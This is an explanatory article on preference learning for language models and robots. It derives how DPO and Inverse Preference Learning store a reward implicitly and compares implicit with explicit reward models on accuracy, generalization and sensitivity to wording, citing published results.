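# What preference learning loses without an explicit reward model

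## Learning from human comparisons, with and without a reward model

Preference learning trains an AI system on human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot cleaning a table. A programmer would have to define a clean table in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and with a rough definition the robot often meets the definition without doing what its owner wanted. But most people can watch two attempts and point to the better one.

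Such a judgement is a preference label. Developers usually train a separate model, called an explicit reward model, to turn these labels into numerical scores, then train the system to score well. In 2023 several groups published reward-free methods, which train the system on the labels directly. The best known are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for language models, and Inverse Preference Learning (IPL), for robots and other control problems. A reward-free method still fits a reward inside another network, so it is not obvious what a developer loses by skipping the explicit reward model.

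### The terms

Both kinds of method use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores for them. The same terms apply to a chatbot and to a robot arm picking up a can.

| Term | Meaning | Chatbot | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The situation in which the system must act | The conversation so far | Joint angles, gripper position, location of the can |
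| Action | What the system does next | An answer | A motor command for the next instant |
| Policy | The probability the system gives each action in each state | The language model | The control network |
| Reward | A number for how good an action is in a state | A score for the answer | A score for each movement |
| Q-function | The total future reward expected after an action, if the system then follows a given policy | The score of the answer | The value of a movement, including what it makes possible later |
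| Reference policy | The policy from which the trained policy should not stray too far, usually the starting point of training | The model before preference training | The policy that produced the recorded movements |

Researchers divide a chatbot's work into states and actions in two ways. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) treats the dialogue so far as the state and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. *Training Overview*, a chapter of Nathan Lambert's online textbook, treats the prompt as the state and the complete answer as one action, after which the episode ends. The whole-answer view fits preference labels more naturally, since people compare whole answers.

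A robot arm's episode runs on after each action, and this is why it needs a Q-function as well as a reward. Formally,

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\big],$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, the later terms are the rewards that follow, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose the arm earns a reward of 1 when it lifts the can and nothing before that. If the lift comes two steps after the arm starts reaching, and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the reach has a reward of 0 but a Q-value of 0.81. For a chatbot whose answer ends the episode, nothing follows the action, so the Q-value of an answer is simply its reward.

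The distance between a policy $\pi$ and its reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

If a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50% while the trained policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical, and it grows without limit as the trained policy shifts probability to answers that the reference policy almost never gives.

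### From comparisons to scores

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking people for absolute scores and found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In the paper's tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute scores. The remaining step is to turn "A is better than B" into a score for A and a score for B.

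The standard bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the probability of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

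The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the probability that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats the other.

The model has to include randomness because people disagree. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The match with the 73% above is a coincidence, since two people who each independently favour A 73% of the time would agree only about 61% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person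 answers at random, reasoning that people sometimes make mistakes however large the difference in quality.

To fit a reward model, developers look for the scores that make the recorded judgements most probable. With $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, they minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

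A reward model that scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other has a loss of 0.31 on that pair. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if the preferred answer is 1 point behind. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss. For a robot, people compare two short clips of movement, and the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, which people took three to five seconds to judge.

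The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change it. The fitted reward therefore has no fixed zero point, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. For InstructGPT, OpenAI set the zero point by shifting the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged zero.

### The two-stage method

In its chatbot form, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually begin by training a language model to imitate answers that people have written. The result serves as the reference policy. They sample several answers to each prompt from it, collect preference labels, and fit the reward model, which is often a copy of the same language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Then they train the policy to maximise

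$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

the average score of its own answers minus a penalty for drifting from the reference policy. The setting $\beta$ fixes the exchange rate between the two.

This second stage runs as a loop in which the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. Nobody has to read these answers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the company then ran the loop on 31,000 prompts that had no human labels.

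In practice, training subtracts the penalty $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score of each answer. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy loses about 2.3$\beta$ points, so it needs a higher score to offset the loss. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main reason for the penalty is that a policy maximising only the learned score may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues likewise wanted to keep the policy within the range of text on which the reward model was valid. They also needed the penalty because, in one of their tasks, people judged only the style of a passage, so they relied on the reference policy to keep the text coherent and on topic.

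Preference learning was first applied to robots. Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model and the policy side by side, sending people clips of the policy's latest behaviour to compare, and used about an hour of human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. In a common offline variant, the developer has a large store of recorded movements without rewards and a smaller set of comparisons. The reward model scores the recordings, a reinforcement learning algorithm fits a Q-function to those scores, and the policy learns to favour actions with high Q-values.

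### Why researchers dropped the reward model

A reward model and the policy trained on it hold much of the same information. For a given $\beta$ and reference policy, each reward function has one best policy, and the reward can be recovered from that policy up to a constant that the comparisons don't determine. Reward-free methods use this link to merge reward learning and policy training. At each step, DPO computes the reward difference that the policy's current probabilities imply between two answers, feeds it into the Bradley-Terry model, and adjusts the policy so that the predictions better match the human labels. IPL does the same with a Q-function in place of the policy. The implicit reward is the score computed from the finished network. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO is still learning a reward model at its core, a point he says people often misunderstand.

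DPO and IPL appeared independently in May 2023, both from Stanford University. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) worked on language models in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) worked on simulated robots in *Inverse Preference Learning*, which describes DPO as concurrent work. *SLiC-HF* (2023), which Lambert dates slightly before DPO, included a variant that trains a language model directly on human comparisons. *Beyond Reward* (2023) proposed a one-step method for control because a single number per action might lose information.

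For language models, the motives for dropping the reward model were largely practical. PPO needs four models at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model, and a value model that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Reinforcement learning on language models was also unreliable. Zheng and colleagues, who set out to make PPO work, describe repeated failed runs and trial and error expensive enough to keep researchers away. DPO instead minimises a standard loss and generates no answers during training.

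Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with about 57% for PPO's, although the team had barely tuned DPO's main setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the result was weak evidence about larger systems. DPO also needed more tuning than it first seemed to. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that people took until about the autumn of 2023 to find the data and settings that made it work.

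Hejna and Sadigh also objected that, in the two-stage method for robots, a mistake in the reward model distorts the Q-function, which in turn distorts the policy. Training a reward model also requires choosing its architecture, size, learning rate, batch size and stopping point, and choosing the stopping point well takes extra human labels for validation. IPL replaces these settings with one number, which controls how strongly training holds the implicit rewards near zero.

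Their results support the point about errors better than the point about size. Across eight simulated tasks, IPL's scores varied between repeated runs by 4.8 points on average, compared with 8.2 for a carefully tuned two-stage method with an ordinary reward model. IPL used about 20% fewer parameters than that method, and the reduction was more than tenfold only when compared with a method that used a large transformer as its reward model. IPL and the two-stage method performed similarly on most tasks, but on one, a hopping robot, the two-stage method scored 103 and IPL scored 75. IPL also still uses reinforcement learning, which DPO avoids. Hejna and Sadigh concede that IPL is sometimes less stable than training on a fixed reward, because its implicit reward changes while the policy trains.

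The direct variant of *SLiC-HF*, which trains without a scoring model, took little more engineering than ordinary fine-tuning, but the model's answers grew longer and longer as training went on. The remedy was to pick the best checkpoint using a separate model trained to rank answers, so a scoring model was still needed to judge the results.

Developers use a reward model not only to supply a training signal but also to label new data, train a policy on answers it has just generated, choose among several answers at run time and compare policies. They can also inspect the reward model for flaws and try to correct any they find. An implicit reward might replace it for some of these uses but not others. The larger claim that a separate reward model keeps a system's objective apart from its competence also needs testing.

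## Where the reward is stored when no reward model is trained

After DPO training, the reward is stored in the difference between two language models. An answer's implicit reward depends on how much more likely the answer is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. After IPL training, the reward is the difference between the value of an action and the value of the state it leads to. Both results follow from short derivations, which also determine what a developer must keep to recover the reward.

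### DPO: a ratio of two policies

The derivation starts from the objective of the two-stage method. For a single prompt $x$, the policy should maximise its average reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference policy. As one average over the policy's own answers, that is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big].$$

Since $r=\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

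$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big].$$

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. The denominator falls short of being a probability distribution only because its values, summed over all answers, do not come to 1. Dividing by the sum,

$$Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

turns it into a proper distribution $q$, and the objective becomes $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)+\beta\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when the policy equals $q$. The best policy is therefore

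$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

In words, the best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same number for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only that difference. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and obtain the DPO loss:

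$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big].$$

It is the usual loss for a reward model, with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ where the reward model's score would be.

Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that a prompt has only three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference policy | True reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
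|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The fourth column adds up to 2.79, which is $Z$, and the logarithm of $Z$ is 1.03. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus 1.03. C's reward is still 1 point higher than B's, so both sets of rewards predict that people prefer C to B 73% of the time.

DPO training starts with the trained policy equal to the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero and every predicted judgement is 50-50. Each label then raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength equal to the probability that the current policy implies for the opposite judgement. At the optimal policy in the table, the 73% of labels that favour C over B each have strength 0.27 and the 27% that favour B each have strength 0.73, so their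 effects cancel and training stops.

Because of the missing constant, implicit rewards can be used to rank answers to the same prompt but not to compare answers to different prompts. If all three answers to a second prompt have a true reward of 2, the best policy for that prompt is the reference policy. Each answer then gets an implicit reward of 0, although it is as good as answer C, which gets 0.97. An explicit reward model has much the same problem, since comparisons within a prompt don't fix its zero point either.

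Storing the reward in a policy also links the scores of different answers, because their probabilities must add up to 1. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert points out that training can therefore reduce the loss while the preferred answer becomes less likely, if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. The lost probability must go to other answers, and their implicit rewards rise even if nobody has judged them.

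### IPL: a Q-function minus the value of what comes next

In DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels because both answers respond to the same prompt. Two clips of a robot usually start in different states and run for many steps, so IPL needs another place to keep the reward. It uses the Q-function. By definition, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

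where $s'$ is the next state and $V(s')$ is the average Q-value of the actions that the policy would take there. Rearranging gives

$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The robot arm earns a reward of 1 for lifting a can, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Reaching for the can has a Q-value of 0.81, gripping it 0.9 and lifting it 1. The implied reward for reaching is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0. The same calculation gives 0 for gripping and 1 for lifting, which is the final step, so it recovers the rewards that produced the Q-values.

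Hejna and Sadigh prove that, for a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function. If $P$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state and action to the next under that policy, then $r=(I-\gamma P)\,Q$. Because $\gamma$ is below 1, $I-\gamma P$ has an inverse, $I+\gamma P+\gamma^2P^2+\dots$, which adds up the discounted future rewards. But if the policy changes, the same Q-function corresponds to a different reward. Suppose that after reaching, the arm grips the can only half the time and otherwise does something worthless. The next state is then worth 0.45, and a Q-value of 0.81 for the reach implies a reward of about 0.4 instead of 0.

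To learn from labels, IPL adds up the implied rewards over each clip, feeds the two totals into the Bradley-Terry model, and adjusts the Q-function until the predictions match the human judgements. A Q-function can fit every label and still belong to a poor policy, so IPL takes $V$ from a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps improving the policy. The rewards also have no fixed zero point, because adding a constant to all of them doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every Q-value, so training could raise the Q-values indefinitely without changing any predicted judgement.

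Hejna and Sadigh prevent this with a regulariser, a penalty of $\lambda$ times the average squared implied reward. It keeps the rewards near zero and discourages large differences in reward between nearly identical actions. When they set $\lambda$ to zero, the score fell from 74 to 10 on one simulated hopping task and from 58 to 14 on a task of picking up and placing a can.

In the version used for the main benchmarks, each training step has three parts:

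1. The Q-function moves to reduce the preference loss plus the regulariser, while $V$ stays fixed.
2. $V$ moves towards the Q-values of the recorded actions. An error counts for 0.7 if $V$ is too low and 0.3 if it is too high, so $V$ settles above the average, closer to the value of the better recorded actions.
3. The policy learns to imitate the recorded actions, with exponentially more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds $V$.

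Only the preference loss needs labels, so the other updates can also use recordings that nobody has compared.

Hejna and Sadigh also prove that IPL converges to the best policy for the reward that minimises the preference loss plus the regulariser. The proof assumes that the regulariser leaves exactly one such reward. Every round of training then fits the same reward, so a better policy can only raise the Q-values, which climb until they reach the optimum. The proof also assumes a reinforcement learning algorithm that would find the best policy if the reward were fixed, a table with a separate entry for every state and action, a regulariser that covers all of them, and a complete fit of the Q-function in every round. The experiments used neural networks, applied the regulariser only to recorded data and took one small step at a time, so the theorem makes the method plausible but doesn't guarantee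 that it works in practice.

DPO is a special case of IPL. If the episode ends after one action, there is no next state, so the implied reward is just the Q-value. With a KL penalty added, the best policy is the reference policy times $e^{Q}$, normalized, and IPL's loss reduces to the DPO loss.

### How well IPL works

The main test used eight sets of recordings, four of simulated walking and hopping robots and four of a simulated arm lifting a cube or moving a can. People had compared 100 or 500 pairs of clips from each set. All the methods below used the same reinforcement learning algorithm but differed in how they obtained the reward. Scores near 100 mean roughly expert performance. Hejna and Sadigh took the results for the LSTM and Preference Transformer methods from an earlier study.

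| Method | Parameters | Average score | Average spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPL | 278,537 | 79 | 4.8 |
| Plain reward model, then Q-learning | 348,426 | 84 | 8.2 |
| Reward model with memory (LSTM), then Q-learning | 508,746 | 70 | 13.9 |
| Preference Transformer, then Q-learning | 2,942,218 | 79 | 9.1 |

The plain method has 69,889 more parameters than IPL, which is the size of its reward network, but it has the highest average score. IPL's saving mattered more when the networks were very small. When both methods had about 14,000 parameters, IPL did better, and the plain method needed about 35,000 to begin to match it.

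The lower spread is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost all of IPL's advantage in spread over the plain method comes from one hopping dataset, where the standard deviation across five runs was 35 for the plain method and 6.7 for IPL. Over the other seven datasets, the two methods' standard deviations average 4.4 and 4.5. Tests on five simulated arm tasks, with labels that a script generated from the simulator's true reward, give the claim a little more support. IPL had the lower spread there at three of the four label-set sizes.

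The implicit reward drifts during training because the Q-network has to fit the labels and find the best policy at the same time. Hejna and Sadigh call this drift a core limitation. In the robot arm example, if the policy learns to grip the can every time instead of half the time, the value of the state after the reach doubles from 0.45 to 0.9. Unless the Q-value of the reach also rises, the implied reward for the reach drops from 0.4 to 0, even though no label has changed. On several datasets, IPL's score peaked early and then fell.

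### What recovering the reward takes

An explicit reward model needs only a prompt and an answer, or a state and an action, to produce a score. A developer who wants the same from a reward-free method needs more:

- **The reference policy.** DPO's score needs the exact reference policy used in training as well as the trained one. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use the score to rank a model's new answers. They run DPO for several rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, so they must keep that older model to compute the score. Each answer has to pass through two full-size language models.
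- **The next state.** IPL's score needs the value of whatever follows the action. A recording includes this. For an action that nobody has tried, the developer needs a simulator or a learned model of the environment, and if outcomes are partly random, a single sample gives only a noisy estimate.
- **A converged policy.** IPL's Q-function and $V$ must belong to the same, settled policy, or the subtraction yields a reward that nothing was trained on. For DPO the formula always returns a number, because any policy is the best policy for its own implicit reward. That number reflects the labels properly only if training has reached its optimum.

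DPO is harder to train to convergence than the three-answer example suggests. In many datasets, each prompt has one pair of answers and one label. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that the loss can then always fall further by widening the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards, and that its minimiser no longer depends on the reference policy. In practice, developers stop training early or use weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, so the size of the implicit rewards depends partly on these choices. An explicit reward model fitted to the same labels has a similar problem with its scale, but its developer can check and rescale the scores before training a policy on them.

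### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The DPO derivation assumes that the best policy can be any distribution. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters, and adjusting them to make one answer more likely also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest match to the true reward among the rewards the policy can express. Which reward is closest depends on which pairs people compared, because each pair is weighted by its number of labels.

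Their example has three answers, called D, E and F here, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities in proportion to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising $\theta$ makes D more likely and E less likely, so no value of $\theta$ can match the true reward, which ranks both D and E above F. Suppose nearly all the labels compare D with F. People prefer D, so DPO raises $\theta$, and E, the best answer, becomes the least likely. With $\beta$ at 10, E falls from 33% to 30% and the average true reward drops from 2.00 to 1.97. A two-stage method with an accurate reward model would lower $\theta$ instead and reach about 2.02. If most of the labels had compared D with E, DPO would have done the same as the two-stage method.

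More labels of the same kind don't help, since the example already assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation. The example is still a toy, though, and a model with billions of parameters can express far more rewards than one with a single parameter. Gopalan and colleagues have some evidence from real models. Their fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty confines these numbers to the part of the reward that the policy cannot express. In effect, AuxDPO stores some of the reward outside the policy again. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 25% before preference training. After training on general preference data, it scored 27% with DPO and 39% with AuxDPO. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 47% with DPO and 52% with AuxDPO. These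 results fit the theory but don't prove that it explains the gains.

A reward model can also be too weak for its task. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two approaches with unlimited data, measuring the true reward minus the KL penalty:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
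| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage method at least as good | Either can win |

The experiments used a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. The policy was weakened by freezing half of its layers, and the reward model by freezing all but its last part. The results matched the table. When both were weak, the two-stage method performed worse, probably because its reward model was weaker than its policy.

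Shi and colleagues argue that a preference is usually harder to represent in a policy than in a reward model. A reward model gives a finished answer one score. A policy chooses one token at a time, so to express the same preference it has to adjust each token's probability according to how well all the answers that could follow it would score. These adjustments depend on the reference policy as well as the reward, and they can be complicated even when the reward is simple. This may explain why OpenAI could train its 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT policy with a reward model of only 6 billion parameters.

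*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a weakness of DPO to the reference policy. If the reference policy strongly favours a rejected answer, DPO's loss can fall while the trained policy still prefers that answer.

### Explicit Preference Optimization

Hu and colleagues go further and drop the implicit reward. Their main complaint is that DPO changes even a good policy. When the trained policy equals the reference policy, every implicit reward is zero and every predicted judgement is 50-50, so the loss pushes the policy away from the reference unless people are indifferent. They prove that DPO and a broad family of related losses cannot improve the policy on prompts where it is poor without also changing it on prompts where it is already ideal.

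The "ideal" policy is one whose probabilities match people's judgements, so that $\pi(y_1)/(\pi(y_1)+\pi(y_2))$ equals the share of people who prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$. For answers A, B and C in the earlier example, this policy gives 9%, 24% and 67%. If the reference policy already had these probabilities, DPO with $\beta$ at 1 would raise C to 87%, as would a two-stage method with the same objective. This is a defect if the developer wants varied answers, in proportion to how many people like them, but not if the developer wants the best answer as often as possible.

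Explicit Preference Optimization (EXPO) trains the policy's probabilities to match the judgements directly, and comes in two forms. The first minimises

$$-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)+\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}$$

and adds a penalty that keeps the policy likely to produce samples drawn from the reference policy. The second moves the policy's share for the preferred answer towards a weighted average of the reference policy's share and the human label. Neither form relies on the link between the best policy and the reward, so early stopping and weight decay don't undermine its rationale.

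AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo to judge a model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's own. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO and the second form of EXPO both won 14.6% of the time. After a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, EXPO won 20.3% and DPO 16.7%. The improvement appears only after this correction, and it comes from one model size.

EXPO still stores the reward in the policy, but in a different place. If the pull towards the reference policy is weak, the trained policy's log-probabilities are Bradley-Terry rewards, up to a constant for each prompt, and the developer can read them without the reference policy. If the pull is strong, the log-probabilities also reflect the reference policy, and the developer needs that policy to separate out the reward.

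## How well implicit and explicit rewards judge new answers

With unlimited preference labels and networks that can express the same set of rewards, an explicit reward model and DPO learn identical rewards from the same labels. Shi and colleagues prove this by showing that both methods minimise the same loss over the same functions. Real label sets are limited, though, and most uses of a reward involve answers that nobody has labelled. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on new pairs, which is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, with 50% expected from guessing.

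### How each form computes a score

A language model produces a hidden representation at each token of a text, a list of a few thousand numbers that encodes the text so far. To predict the next token, the model multiplies this list by a large matrix to get a value for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the values into probabilities.

An explicit reward model has a different last layer. It takes the hidden representation $h(x,y)$ at the end of the prompt and answer and multiplies it by a single list of learned weights $u$, called a linear head:

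$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u\cdot h(x,y).$$

An implicit reward keeps the original last layer. Because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the log-ratio that defines the reward is a sum over tokens:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\sum_t \log\frac{\pi(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\,|\,x,y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The starting model, the labels and the loss can be the same in both cases. But two answers that say the same thing in different words may have similar hidden representations, while their implicit scores come from the probabilities of different tokens.

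### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained both kinds of reward on three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using one of three preference datasets each time. They then measured accuracy on unseen pairs from the same dataset and from five others, which included comparisons of summaries and of answers based on web searches.

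The explicit and implicit rewards were about equally accurate on unseen pairs from the training collection, where the explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On the other collections, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

Lin and colleagues also changed one thing at a time, using the 2-billion-parameter model. In one test, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles judged by the same people. In the other, they kept the same kind of prompts but took the answers from a different language model, and GPT-4 judged them. The explicit reward did better than the implicit one in both tests. The second test resembles training, when a policy's answers drift away from those in the labelled data.

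Even a 3-point gap can matter when a developer trains on the reward's rankings. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with DPO on labelled data, then for two more rounds. In each extra round, the model wrote answers to new prompts, one of the two rewards ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the rankings. The figures below are the share of comparisons with GPT-4's answers that the model won on the AlpacaEval benchmark, corrected for length.

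| Reward that ranked the answers | Starting model | After DPO on labelled data | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The two extra rounds added 3.8 points with the explicit reward and 1.0 point with the implicit one. These results come from one small model, with no measure of variation between runs, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

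### Sensitivity to wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. They work out how one training step on a labelled pair changes the score of some other answer $\bar y$. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden representations fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change is

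$$\Delta r(\bar y)=\eta\,g\;h(\bar y)\cdot\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the probability that the current scores imply for the opposite judgement. The score of the new answer rises if its representation is more like that of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. Its wording matters only through the representation.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new answer and one from a labelled answer. Each term measures how similar the contexts of the two tokens are and multiplies the result by a coefficient

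$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[\text{same token}]-p-q+o.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new answer's token in the labelled answer's context, $q$ is the probability of the labelled answer's token in the new answer's context, and $o$ is the overlap between the two sets of next-token probabilities. $\rho$ is positive when the tokens match, and usually negative when they differ but each is likely in the other's context.

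Suppose in both contexts the model gives "Yes" a probability of 50%, "Sure" 40% and a third word 10%. The overlap is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the preferred answer contains "Yes", the coefficient for another "Yes" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, and for "Sure" it is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. This part of the update raises the score of an answer with "Yes" and lowers the score of one with "Sure", although the two words mean the same thing. Tokens in the rejected answer have the opposite effect and can raise the scores of their synonyms.

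The simplest case is a one-token answer. Suppose people prefer "Yes" to "No" and nobody has judged "Sure" or "Nope". The reference policy gives the first two words 30% each and the other two 20% each, and $\beta$ is 1. Training might raise "Yes" to 62% and lower "No" to 8%, with "Sure" and "Nope" both falling to 15%. Both then have an implicit reward of −0.29, so neither ranks above the other. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers and fixed representations, an implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% throughout training. An explicit reward model trained on the same labels can rank "Sure" above "Nope" if the representation of "Sure" is close enough to that of "Yes".

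With longer answers, an implicit reward can do worse than guessing. In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements. The preferred answers expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement, in a few fixed wordings. Both kinds of reward learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit rewards still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards got only about 2% right. Training them to favor the original phrases for agreement had also lowered their scores for other ways of agreeing.

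That experiment was designed to expose the problem and had only eight distinct answers in its training data. The same paper also reports tests on ordinary preference data with six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the test on reworded answers, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers or translated them into French or Spanish.

| Training labels | Test pairs | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
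|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Unseen pairs from the same collection | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same pairs, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Unseen pairs from the same collection | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths pairs from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the clearest sign that the implicit reward depends on wording. It had learned to judge maths answers almost perfectly in one collection, but its accuracy was close to chance on another.

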